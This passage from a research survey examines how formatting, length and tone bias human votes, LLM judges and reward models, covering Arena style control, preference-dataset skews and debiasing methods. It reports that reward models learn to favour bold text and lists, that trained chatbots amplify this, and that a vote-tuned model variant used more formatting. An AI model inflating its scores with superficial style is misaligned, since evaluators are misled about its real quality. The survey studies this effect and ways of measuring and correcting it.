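In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and tone. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash label each model's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, then added the labels and a count of emoji to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

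Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them and rewarded the models that did. In those cases, the tone is part of what the user asked for, so a regression that treats it only as style may take away credit for following the request. The same problem arises with formatting when a user has asked for a list.

Arena planned to add sentiment control to every category, but it is unclear whether it did. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to late October 2026, has no entry about the change.

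Style control appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking, although this is not stated outright in any entry. The best evidence is an exception Arena made for its search ranking in August 2025. Arena had noticed that style had different effects on answers from search models than in ordinary chat, and it announced that the search ranking would default to the plain Bradley–Terry model while the team studied the difference. This would make little sense if the plain model were already the default elsewhere. Arena's public data for July 2026 contained both raw and style-controlled rankings, which Zilinskas and colleagues used in their comparisons.

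Arena has since used the same kind of regression to correct other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it had inserted into ordinary one-model chats. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. The correction for the left-hand side is easier to defend than one for formatting. If Arena assigns the sides at random, an answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so the correction removes only bias. Formatting is produced by the model and may be better in answers with more content, so correcting for it could also remove real differences in quality.

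### SEAL Showdown

Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, collects votes during people's everyday chats. Users of the company's chat application occasionally see an answer from a second, unnamed model next to one from the model they are using, and say which they prefer. The application displays markdown as rich text.

In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale's style control covers length, the number of markdown elements and loading time. Voters tended to prefer longer, more formatted and slower answers. The report gives no coefficients, so the size of the markdown effect is unknown.

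OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often return little markdown when called through the API, and Scale AI showed their answers unchanged. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth in the rankings and raised o4-mini's score, but not its place. Controlling for length made a bigger difference to models with long answers, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. With all three controls applied, o3 was back in ninth.

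The result for o3 is consistent with a human preference for formatting, and Scale AI interprets it that way. Scale AI could have tested this directly by showing some voters o3's answers with markdown added, but did not.

### Compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of formatting and human votes. Their main regression uses 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA. They dropped ties and counted only the text on the screen when each person voted.

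They report how much higher the odds of winning are for an answer that has more of a feature than its rival, by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference). The three columns come from regressions with more and more features:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
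| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Between two equally matched models, a 19% rise in the odds raises the chance of winning only from 50% to about 54%, and an 11% rise raises it to about 53%. Bold is still the strongest formatting feature in every column. The +1.7% for lists and the +0.8% for code blocks could be chance.

The last column uses 127,092 votes because some answers lacked one of the language measurements. Within this smaller set, bold's figure still fell from 20.4% with formatting alone to 11.0% with everything included, so the missing votes did not cause the fall.

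Varied vocabulary, one of the language features, had a stronger link with winning than bold did. It was measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words. Each standard deviation increase went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, and the measure is almost unrelated to answer length. Voters may like varied wording, or it may be a sign of a more specific answer.

Length had a figure of only 8.3%, below bold's. This coefficient is not comparable with the one from LMSYS, though the two findings seem to contradict each other. The French regression includes several language measures that overlap with length and account for much of its effect. LMSYS also used relative differences, while Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute ones.

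Much of the link between bold and winning comes from differences between models. The figure for bold was 29.1% when the researchers left the models' identities out of the full regression, and 11.0% when they included them. Models that use more bold tend to win more votes, for whatever reason.

#### When bold goes with winning

When people voted after a single exchange with the models, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning. When they voted after several exchanges, the figure was 7.4%. Controlling for length and language reduced the two figures to 15.8% and 3.1%. This fits the researchers' suspicion that formatting matters most when voters have little else to judge by. However, people choose whether to continue a chat, so those who voted later may have had different questions or aims. LLM judges usually see only one or two exchanges, and people's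 votes are most closely linked to bold text in short chats.

The figure for bold was highest for politics and government, at 63.7%, and only 20.9% for science and technology. Soumik's judges, by contrast, favoured markdown most on technical questions. Some subjects have few votes, so their exact order means little.

Sorting the votes by task gives the presentation view some support. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks, so people seem to like them where there is code to show. Bold was associated with higher odds in eight of the nine kinds of task, including advice (38.9%), coding (28.1%) and writing (15.1%). The exception was translation (−11.8%), which could be chance. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules, and about a third fell into "other".

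#### Changes in the ranking

Controlling for formatting barely changes the overall order of the 116 models, and the ratings before and after correlate at 0.985. But a few models that use a lot of formatting fall a long way. Mistral Large drops from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th.

Controlling for length and language as well as formatting moves 36 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places and GPT-5.3 rises 43. Yet the regression with formatting alone matched 63.5% of the votes used to fit it, and adding length and language raised that only to 64.2%. When many models have similar ratings, small changes in rating can cause large changes in rank.

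The effect was larger on Compar:IA's live site, which uses newer votes and its own control for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the controlled ranking more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from other evaluations and does not validate the method. The controlled ranking also surprisingly placed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 4th and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th.

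#### Comparison with outside benchmarks

To look for better evidence, the researchers compared the raw and controlled rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use arena votes. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
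| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Correlations were slightly lower with the formatting control on all seven benchmarks, whereas the bias view predicts they would be higher. None of the drops is statistically significant. The benchmarks share many of the same models, so the drops are not independent, and their shared direction could be due to chance.

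The Epoch index is the most informative comparison because it covers the most models. Its change was −0.014 (95% interval −0.079 to +0.054), so a large improvement is unlikely, but a small one is possible. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium are not among the 38 models, so the index cannot show whether the largest moves on the live site were right.

The full control did worse than the raw ranking on six of the seven benchmarks. The exception was Aider Polyglot, which had only ten models and a very wide interval. This pattern fits the overlap view, but the differences could also be due to chance.

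The formatting control had the opposite effect on agreement with Arena's rankings, which also come from human votes. The correlation with Arena's raw overall ranking rose from 0.792 to 0.800, and with its style-controlled overall ranking from 0.768 to 0.808, but neither rise is statistically significant. A larger gain is expected for the style-controlled ranking because applying similar corrections to two rankings should make them more alike, whether or not the corrections are good. The full control lowered the correlation with the raw overall ranking to 0.710, the only difference in any of these comparisons that is clearly larger than chance would explain.

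### Why these regressions are not stripping tests

None of these vote studies edited the answers. Each voter compared answers from two models, which differed in facts, wording and length as well as formatting. None of the regressions controls for whether the answer was correct, so they may attribute to formatting some wins that were due to content, which is the concern behind the overlap view.

The regression can also underestimate how much people like headings. If models add headings mainly when they are padding a weak answer, those answers will lose votes because of their weak content.

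Such a coefficient can be misleading. In Showdown, answers that loaded more slowly won more votes, but few people would expect a developer to make a chatbot more popular by adding a delay. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the link. Something unmeasured could also explain Markdown's coefficient, though it is at least plausible that people like headings for their own sake.

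Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that used more bold, lists and headings had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. But the ratings come from the same votes, so the formatting itself may have raised them.

The votes also aren't directly comparable with the same-answer tests of LLM judges. GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% win rate for bold text comes from pairs that differed only in bold, while the figure of about 54% for French voters comes from pairs in which one answer had somewhat more bold and the content also differed. People might choose bold just as often as GPT-4 Turbo if they saw the same pairs.

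LMSYS, like Zilinskas and colleagues, wanted randomised trials to settle the question. Zilinskas and colleagues cite related evidence from education, a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies and 12,201 people. It found that cues in teaching materials, such as headings, emphasis and visual pointers, on average helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems. The people in those studies were learning from lessons rather than choosing between chatbots, but the finding suggests that not all formatting is decoration.

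## What preference data rewards and what models learn from it

In every preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers contained more bold text and lists than the rejected ones. Even a small difference in the training data can give a reward model a strong preference for formatting, and a chatbot trained with that reward model then formats much more. It is harder to show that the labellers were wrong, since in the largest controlled comparison with human readers so far, people liked structured answers about as much as reward models did.

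### Counting bold text and lists

The simplest way to look for a skew is to count. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many of the preferred answers contained bold text or a list, and did the same for the rejected answers:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Pairs | Bold, preferred | Bold, rejected | Lists, preferred | Lists, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 49,865 | 7.61% | 4.54% | 38.84% | 31.67% |
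| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 42.76% | 16.78% | 61.73% | 49.96% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 3.15% | 2.62% | 34.52% | 27.88% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixture | 700,000 | 2.40% | 1.74% | 14.99% | 10.77% |

LMSYS-Arena contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and RLHFlow-Preference combines many public datasets, including UltraFeedback.

The skew toward bold is largest in AlpacaEval, where bold was 2.5 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones. The ratio was 1.7 in the Arena votes and 1.2 in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favours these elements more than people do. They suggest that UltraFeedback is less skewed because GPT-4 scored each answer there on four qualities (following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), and the average score decided which answer was better. The other datasets relied on an overall preference, which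 leaves more room for appearance to influence the choice.

This explanation fits bold text but not lists. Lists were 1.24 times as common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers as in its rejected ones, almost the same ratio as in AlpacaEval and the Arena votes.

### Why the counts can mislead

Suppose a strong model uses bold in 40% of its answers and a weak model in 10%, and labellers prefer the strong model's answer 70% of the time because it is more accurate. Bold will then appear in 31% of the preferred answers and 19% of the rejected ones, even though the labellers paid no attention to it.

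Something like this may have happened in AlpacaEval, where one of the two answers always comes from GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the 258 models in the data presumably lost to it, so GPT-4 Turbo probably wrote most of the preferred answers. If it uses more bold than its typical rival, much of the gap between 43% and 17% comes from its writing habits, and the comparison with Arena's voters is weaker evidence of GPT-4's preferences as a judge. Length is another possible explanation, since the preferred answers were 13% to 36% longer on average, depending on the dataset.

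Counts can also miss a real preference. If both answers in every pair have headings, you can't tell from the labels whether anyone likes headings. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its labellers express. It finds features with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a text's numerical representation into a limited number of recognisable features, so researchers don't have to decide in advance to look for bold or lists. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same technique to six datasets and reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal. Its example, which emerged without a search for formatting, is an answer of several paragraphs with headers.

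### People and GPT-4 on the same pairs

A fairer comparison of people with GPT-4 has both label the same answers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, did this with 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which answer in each pair had more of a given trait, such as structured formatting. The researchers then measured how closely each group's choices followed that trait:

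strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly had more of the trait, and κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If the labeller declares no ties, strength equals the share of all pairs in which the labeller chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share in which the labeller chose the answer with less. For example, strength is 0.25 if the labeller chose the answer with more of the trait in 50% of pairs and the answer with less in 25%, and the other 25% had no clear difference.

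| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |

GPT-4 Turbo is highest and experts are usually lowest, which matches Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, but the gaps are modest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do. Its labels may also just be more consistent. Careless or variable labels push every strength towards zero, whatever the labellers prefer.

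In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had the highest strength of any trait, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16 and factual correctness at 0.11. This does not necessarily mean that voters care more about formatting than correctness. Two answers probably differ in formatting more often, and a trait that rarely differs gets a low strength even if it decides the vote whenever it does differ. Findeis and colleagues also warn that these figures are all correlations and do not show what voters meant to reward.

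### What a regression on citations adds

A regression like the one behind style control can account for cases where a strong model also uses a lot of bold text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to citations, which, like formatting, can make an answer look good whether or not anyone checks them. Its main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, labelled by 102 researchers. The regression also controls for the length of each answer and for how much of its content the other answer lacks.

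People preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but made fewer citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in source diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. Simply counting citations in preferred and rejected answers would have mixed the two effects.

Four LLM judges labelled the same pairs, and all of them favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered preference for an answer by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic and 2.1 points with Llama 3.3, but had no clear effect with the other two.

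In a second dataset, ResearchQA, the researchers edited only the reference list of one answer in each pair. Shuffling the words in the titles, or replacing the years with wrong ones, made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But wrong years in the past reduced the judges' preference more than impossible years in the future, which should be easier to spot. The judges evidently respond to reference lists, though it is unclear whether they assess the citations' validity.

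Hou and colleagues observe that labellers often receive only vague criteria, so a reward model has to infer from their choices what made an answer better. They add that an LLM judge can learn to rely on a feature that did not cause those choices. So even if labellers chose answers only for their accuracy, a reward model could learn that bold text predicts a win.

### How little data it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested what a reward model learns from biased labels by controlling the bias in the data. They started with UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4 had scored one answer clearly higher than the other, and removed every pair containing the formatting pattern under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

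They trained Llama-3-8B-it, a small open chatbot, as a reward model on each mixture and gave it a same-answer test with 200 pairs:

| Biased pairs added | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The two columns come from separate reward models, because each model was trained with added pairs for only one pattern. The full set had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Adding them raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5% and the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. Most of the effect on lists came from the first 0.14%.

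So few pairs can have such a large effect because they are unusually clear. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in facts, length and tone, so a formatting preference is only one of many possible explanations for the label. In the added pairs, formatting is the only difference, and the formatted version wins every time. The same-answer test uses pairs made the same way, so it is close to ideal for detecting what the reward model has just learned. The figures do not show that 500 naturally occurring pairs in which the winning answer has a list would have as large an effect.

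But ordinary data can produce the same result without any added pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the UltraFeedback pairs without removing the formatted answers, it chose bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. UltraFeedback had the weakest skew for bold in the first table, and only about 3% of its answers contained bold. The pairs with a clear score gap may be more skewed than the whole dataset, but a mild skew in the counts evidently doesn't guarantee a mild bias in the reward model.

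The reward model in the top row saw no bold in its preference data, yet it seems to have slightly preferred bold (57.5%), by just enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. It presumably inherited the preference from the chatbot it was built on.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Developers can pass a reward model's preferences on to a chatbot in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues tested three:

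- Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks one.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the reward model score the chatbot's answers during training, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely without letting it drift too far from where it started.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

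The researchers used a reward model to create the preference pairs here, although DPO doesn't need one. The chatbot wrote five answers to each prompt. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected answer.

Best-of-n moderately increased the use of bold and lists. With a reward model biased towards both, the share of selected answers containing bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. This method can only choose among answers the chatbot already writes.

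Training had a much larger effect. The researchers took a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold and trained it with the same doubly biased reward model in three ways. Two of these were offline DPO, which creates all its preference pairs at the start, and iterative DPO, which creates new pairs from the chatbot's latest answers in each of three rounds.

| Chatbot | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | School mathematics |
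|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

PPO and iterative DPO both train on answers the model generates during training, so each round can build on the formatting added in the last. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as offline DPO did on 60,000.

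Iterative DPO more than tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, but no method changed the mathematics score by as much as four points. AlpacaEval's judge is a GPT-4 model that favours bold text, and the benchmark's length correction does not adjust for formatting. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new bold text and lists. The rest could be real improvement in qualities that a mathematics test doesn't measure, such as following instructions.

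None of the iterative or PPO runs used a reward model without added bias, so the table doesn't show how much the added pairs contributed. The pairs may not have been essential. Zhang and colleagues also give results for a model that other researchers trained with iterative DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model built on ordinary preference data. That chatbot used bold in 41.5% of its answers. In a separate offline experiment with Llama-3-8B-it, even the reward model whose training data contained no bold or lists made the chatbot use more of both.

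In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared its published answers with those of the public version on the same prompts. The Arena version used more bold and italics in almost every pair (strength 0.96) and was somewhat worse at keeping to a requested output format (−0.14). One cannot tell from the answers how Meta trained the two versions, so this is only suggestive evidence that training for votes leads to more formatting.

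### Removing the preference from a reward model

Zhang and colleagues eliminated the format bias in their reward model by deleting every training pair that contained bold or lists. This removed 57% of their pairs, and the model became worse at recognising good answers.

Their alternative is a reward model with two outputs, a quality score and a format score. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer the labeller preferred, as in an ordinary reward model. An extra term pushes anything related to formatting out of the quality score and into the format score:

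loss = −log σ(total score of preferred answer − total score of rejected answer) + λ × (|ρ(quality score, n)| − ρ(format score, n))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model, n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Training tries to make the loss small. The first part falls when the preferred answer gets the higher total. The second part falls when the quality score has no correlation with n and the format score has a strong one. The number λ sets how much the second part counts. After training, the developer can discard the format score and use only the quality score. (The paper says that its tests used the format score alone, but this looks like a slip.)

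Bold was so rare in the data that many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. The first version of the method reduced the preference for bold to 56.0% but cut accuracy on chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2%. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by grouping the pairs that contained bold into the same batches and skipping the extra term for the rest.

The table compares the methods by win rate in same-answer tests and by accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models:

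| Training | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The two-score model lost almost all of its preference for formatting. Its accuracy fell by about as much as chance might explain, and its score on reasoning rose by 4.6 points. The bias view predicts this result.

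However, the test could not have shown much else. Before measuring accuracy, the researchers removed every RewardBench pair in which only one answer had bold or a list, because the labels on those pairs might be biased. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the pairs on which a justified preference for formatting would have helped. The result shows that a reward model can judge content without relying on formatting, but not whether readers would have wanted it to ignore the formatting.

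### Structured answers that people also preferred

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers that had the same content. It studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs by RATE's double rewriting, with more of the feature in one answer than in the other.

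Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's public collection of 80,000 pairs, scored the same answers. For three of the features, the reward models favored the answer with more of the feature far more often than people did. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. On vagueness, their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs.

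The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, their strongest preference by far, but people chose it about as often. The models and the human majority disagreed on only 12.6% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature.

This supports the presentation view much more strongly than the result from Soumik's two readers, who chose markdown 57% of the time. The majority rule somewhat exaggerates the human preference. If each person independently chose the structured answer 80% of the time, a majority of three would choose it about 90% of the time, but even 80% is far above 57%. The instructions may also have increased the preference, since they told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers. The paper's appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying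 mistake, because the flattery prompt would have left the two answers with nearly identical structure, which would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

If the reward models and the people each chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but independently of each other, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The actual rate was 12.6%, which is only a little better, so the low disagreement doesn't show that the models can identify when structure helps.

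#### What the correlations average over

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how each feature correlated with the preferences of people and of a reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. People did like structure, so these averages do not describe formatting. The contrast comes from the other features, especially length, which had a correlation of 0.67 with the reward model's preferences.

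The researchers traced the preferences to the training data by examining 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. In 26.4% of these pairs, only one answer was a list, and the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. This skew is larger than a simple count suggests, with lists appearing in about 60% of preferred answers and 51% of rejected ones. The reward models could have learned their preference for structure from these pairs.

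The same explanation does not work for vagueness. When only one answer was vague, labellers rejected it about 96% of the time, yet the reward models chose the vague version in roughly 61% of the controlled pairs. The two measurements may have picked out different kinds of vagueness, but the mismatch is still a reason not to assume that every preference in a reward model comes from a matching skew in its data.

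#### A repair that overcorrected

To weaken these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on new examples. For structure, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer was a list and had GPT-4o restructure the rejected answer. They kept the original labels, which gave them 750 examples in which the structured answer was the rejected one. They added 250 ordinary examples to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

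Across the five features, the reward models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. With only 100 pairs, that rise could be partly chance, but the researchers plausibly explain that the models had favored structure about as much as people did, so training them to favor it less moved them away from human preferences.

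Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who relied only on that benchmark would have concluded that the repair was harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that few of its pairs contrast an answer that has a list with one that does not. A better set of examples for structure would probably include some where a list that adds nothing loses and some where a list that people found useful wins, so the reward model could learn to tell them apart.

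## Whether scores corrected for formatting measure quality better

Correcting for formatting improves scores only if the new scores follow the quality of the answers more closely. Checking this requires a measure of quality that formatting cannot influence, but researchers have mostly used human votes, and voters may like formatting too. The best independent evidence is for asking the judge to reason before it decides, but even that shows a clear improvement for only one of five judges.

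### The charge against judge scores

In work first released in 2024, Feuer and colleagues argued that LLM judges reward style at the expense of accuracy and safety. Their judges are now several generations old, so the numbers are out of date, but we can still see from them why people wanted corrections.

The researchers changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge gave an overall preference and separate ones for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. They then compared different models' scores. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

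"Style" here depends on how the judge interpreted the word, and it covers more than markdown. The near-perfect correlation also doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that picked the better answer first and then rated its style higher too would produce the same correlation.

An editing experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the answers of their top-scoring model, altered all of them in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

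| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that scored 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained a false statement, and to below 2 if every answer were sarcastic. Sarcasm is the larger edit, since it runs through the whole answer while the error is a single fact. GPT-4o mini may also have missed many of the errors, which would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for style. Either way, a benchmark that deducts so little for false statements is a poor guide to accuracy.

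#### SOS-Bench

To compare judge scores with known answers, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Over Style". It has 152,380 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows three models before and after DPO training on UltraFeedback:

| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
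| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

In every case, the judge's score rose and world knowledge fell. For Magpie, the judge's score more than doubled. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues' reward model learned a strong preference for bold text from UltraFeedback, so extra formatting may account for some of the rise on Arena-Hard, though the researchers did not measure it.

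Earlier in training, when the models learned from example answers, those given more data scored higher on SOS-Bench. Dataset size (on a log scale) accounted for 93% of the variation in world knowledge scores, 85% in instruction following and 76% in safety, but only 28% in Arena-Hard scores.

According to the paper's summary, judges' preferences "do not correlate with concrete measures" of these qualities. This claim is too strong, because Magpie had both the largest rise on Arena-Hard and a clear gain in safety. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores also correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks that mostly check responses against known answers. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the 0.51 is about −0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.65 with LiveBench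 and 0.68 with HELM.

Later work addresses part of this criticism. Recent judges are better at recognising wrong answers, as GPT-5.6's results on RM-Bench showed, and evaluators now have several ways to correct for style. But a judge can stop rewarding bold text and still miss false statements.

### Stripping the answers before judging

The simplest correction is to strip the formatting from both answers, judge them again, and publish the new win rate. This assumes that the formatting conveyed no information and that readers would not miss it. Soumik recommends that evaluators normalise formatting before comparing models, but did not test whether this makes the verdicts more accurate.

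Stripping the formatting could make scores less accurate. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 75% of the time when both answers have equal formatting, 85% when the better answer has more, and 60% when the worse answer has more. If the better answer has more formatting in half of all pairs, the judge is right 72.5% of the time, and stripping raises that to 75%. If the better answer has more formatting in 70% of pairs, the judge is right 77.5% of the time, and stripping lowers that to 75%.

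In the second case, formatting is a useful clue to quality. Dubois and colleagues note that such clues can become unreliable once developers optimise for them. There is therefore more reason to strip formatting on a leaderboard where developers compete than in a private comparison between two models that nobody has tuned for the judge.

RM-Bench cannot show which case is more common, because it uses each style equally often for right and wrong answers. To find out, an evaluator would need ordinary answers that experts had graded for accuracy.

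### Telling the judge to ignore formatting

As an alternative, Soumik suggests telling the judge to disregard formatting, but doesn't test this either. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and leaves tables and code intact, but it works only if the judge can follow it.

Telling a judge to ignore formatting may not remove its bias. GPT-4 favored answers by position even though Zheng and colleagues' prompt told it to ignore their order, though newer models may follow such instructions better. A judge could also overcorrect and start penalizing markdown. A same-answer test with the new prompt would detect either remaining bias or overcorrection, but it would not show whether the judge had become better at finding the right answer.

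### Asking the judge to reason first

Soumik tested other changes to the prompt. The minimal baseline prompt asked for a verdict with a reason. A second prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A combined method also asked for scores on five criteria, judged each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

Having the judges reason before giving a verdict lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 (a win rate of 88% to 80%) and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49 (84% to about 75%). Both judges still strongly favoured markdown. If the two rounds were separate samples, each drop would have a margin of error of about 0.2, so chance could explain either one. The real margin is probably smaller because both rounds used the same pairs.

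The combined method did not have the same effect, although it also asked for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed, at 0.74, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose to 0.73. Judging in both orders cannot remove a preference for markdown, since a judge with a firm preference will choose the markdown answer both times.

Reasoning also seems to have made some judges favour longer answers more. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o had no clear preference between short answers and padded ones (−0.04), but it favoured the padded ones after reasoning (0.26). Claude Sonnet 4 went from −0.12 to 0.06. Perhaps a judge that lists the strengths of each answer finds more to list in a long one.

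#### Two ways of checking the verdicts

Soumik compared the verdicts with human votes on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, and with known answers on about 200 pairs from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched:

| Judge | MT-Bench, minimal | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, minimal | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
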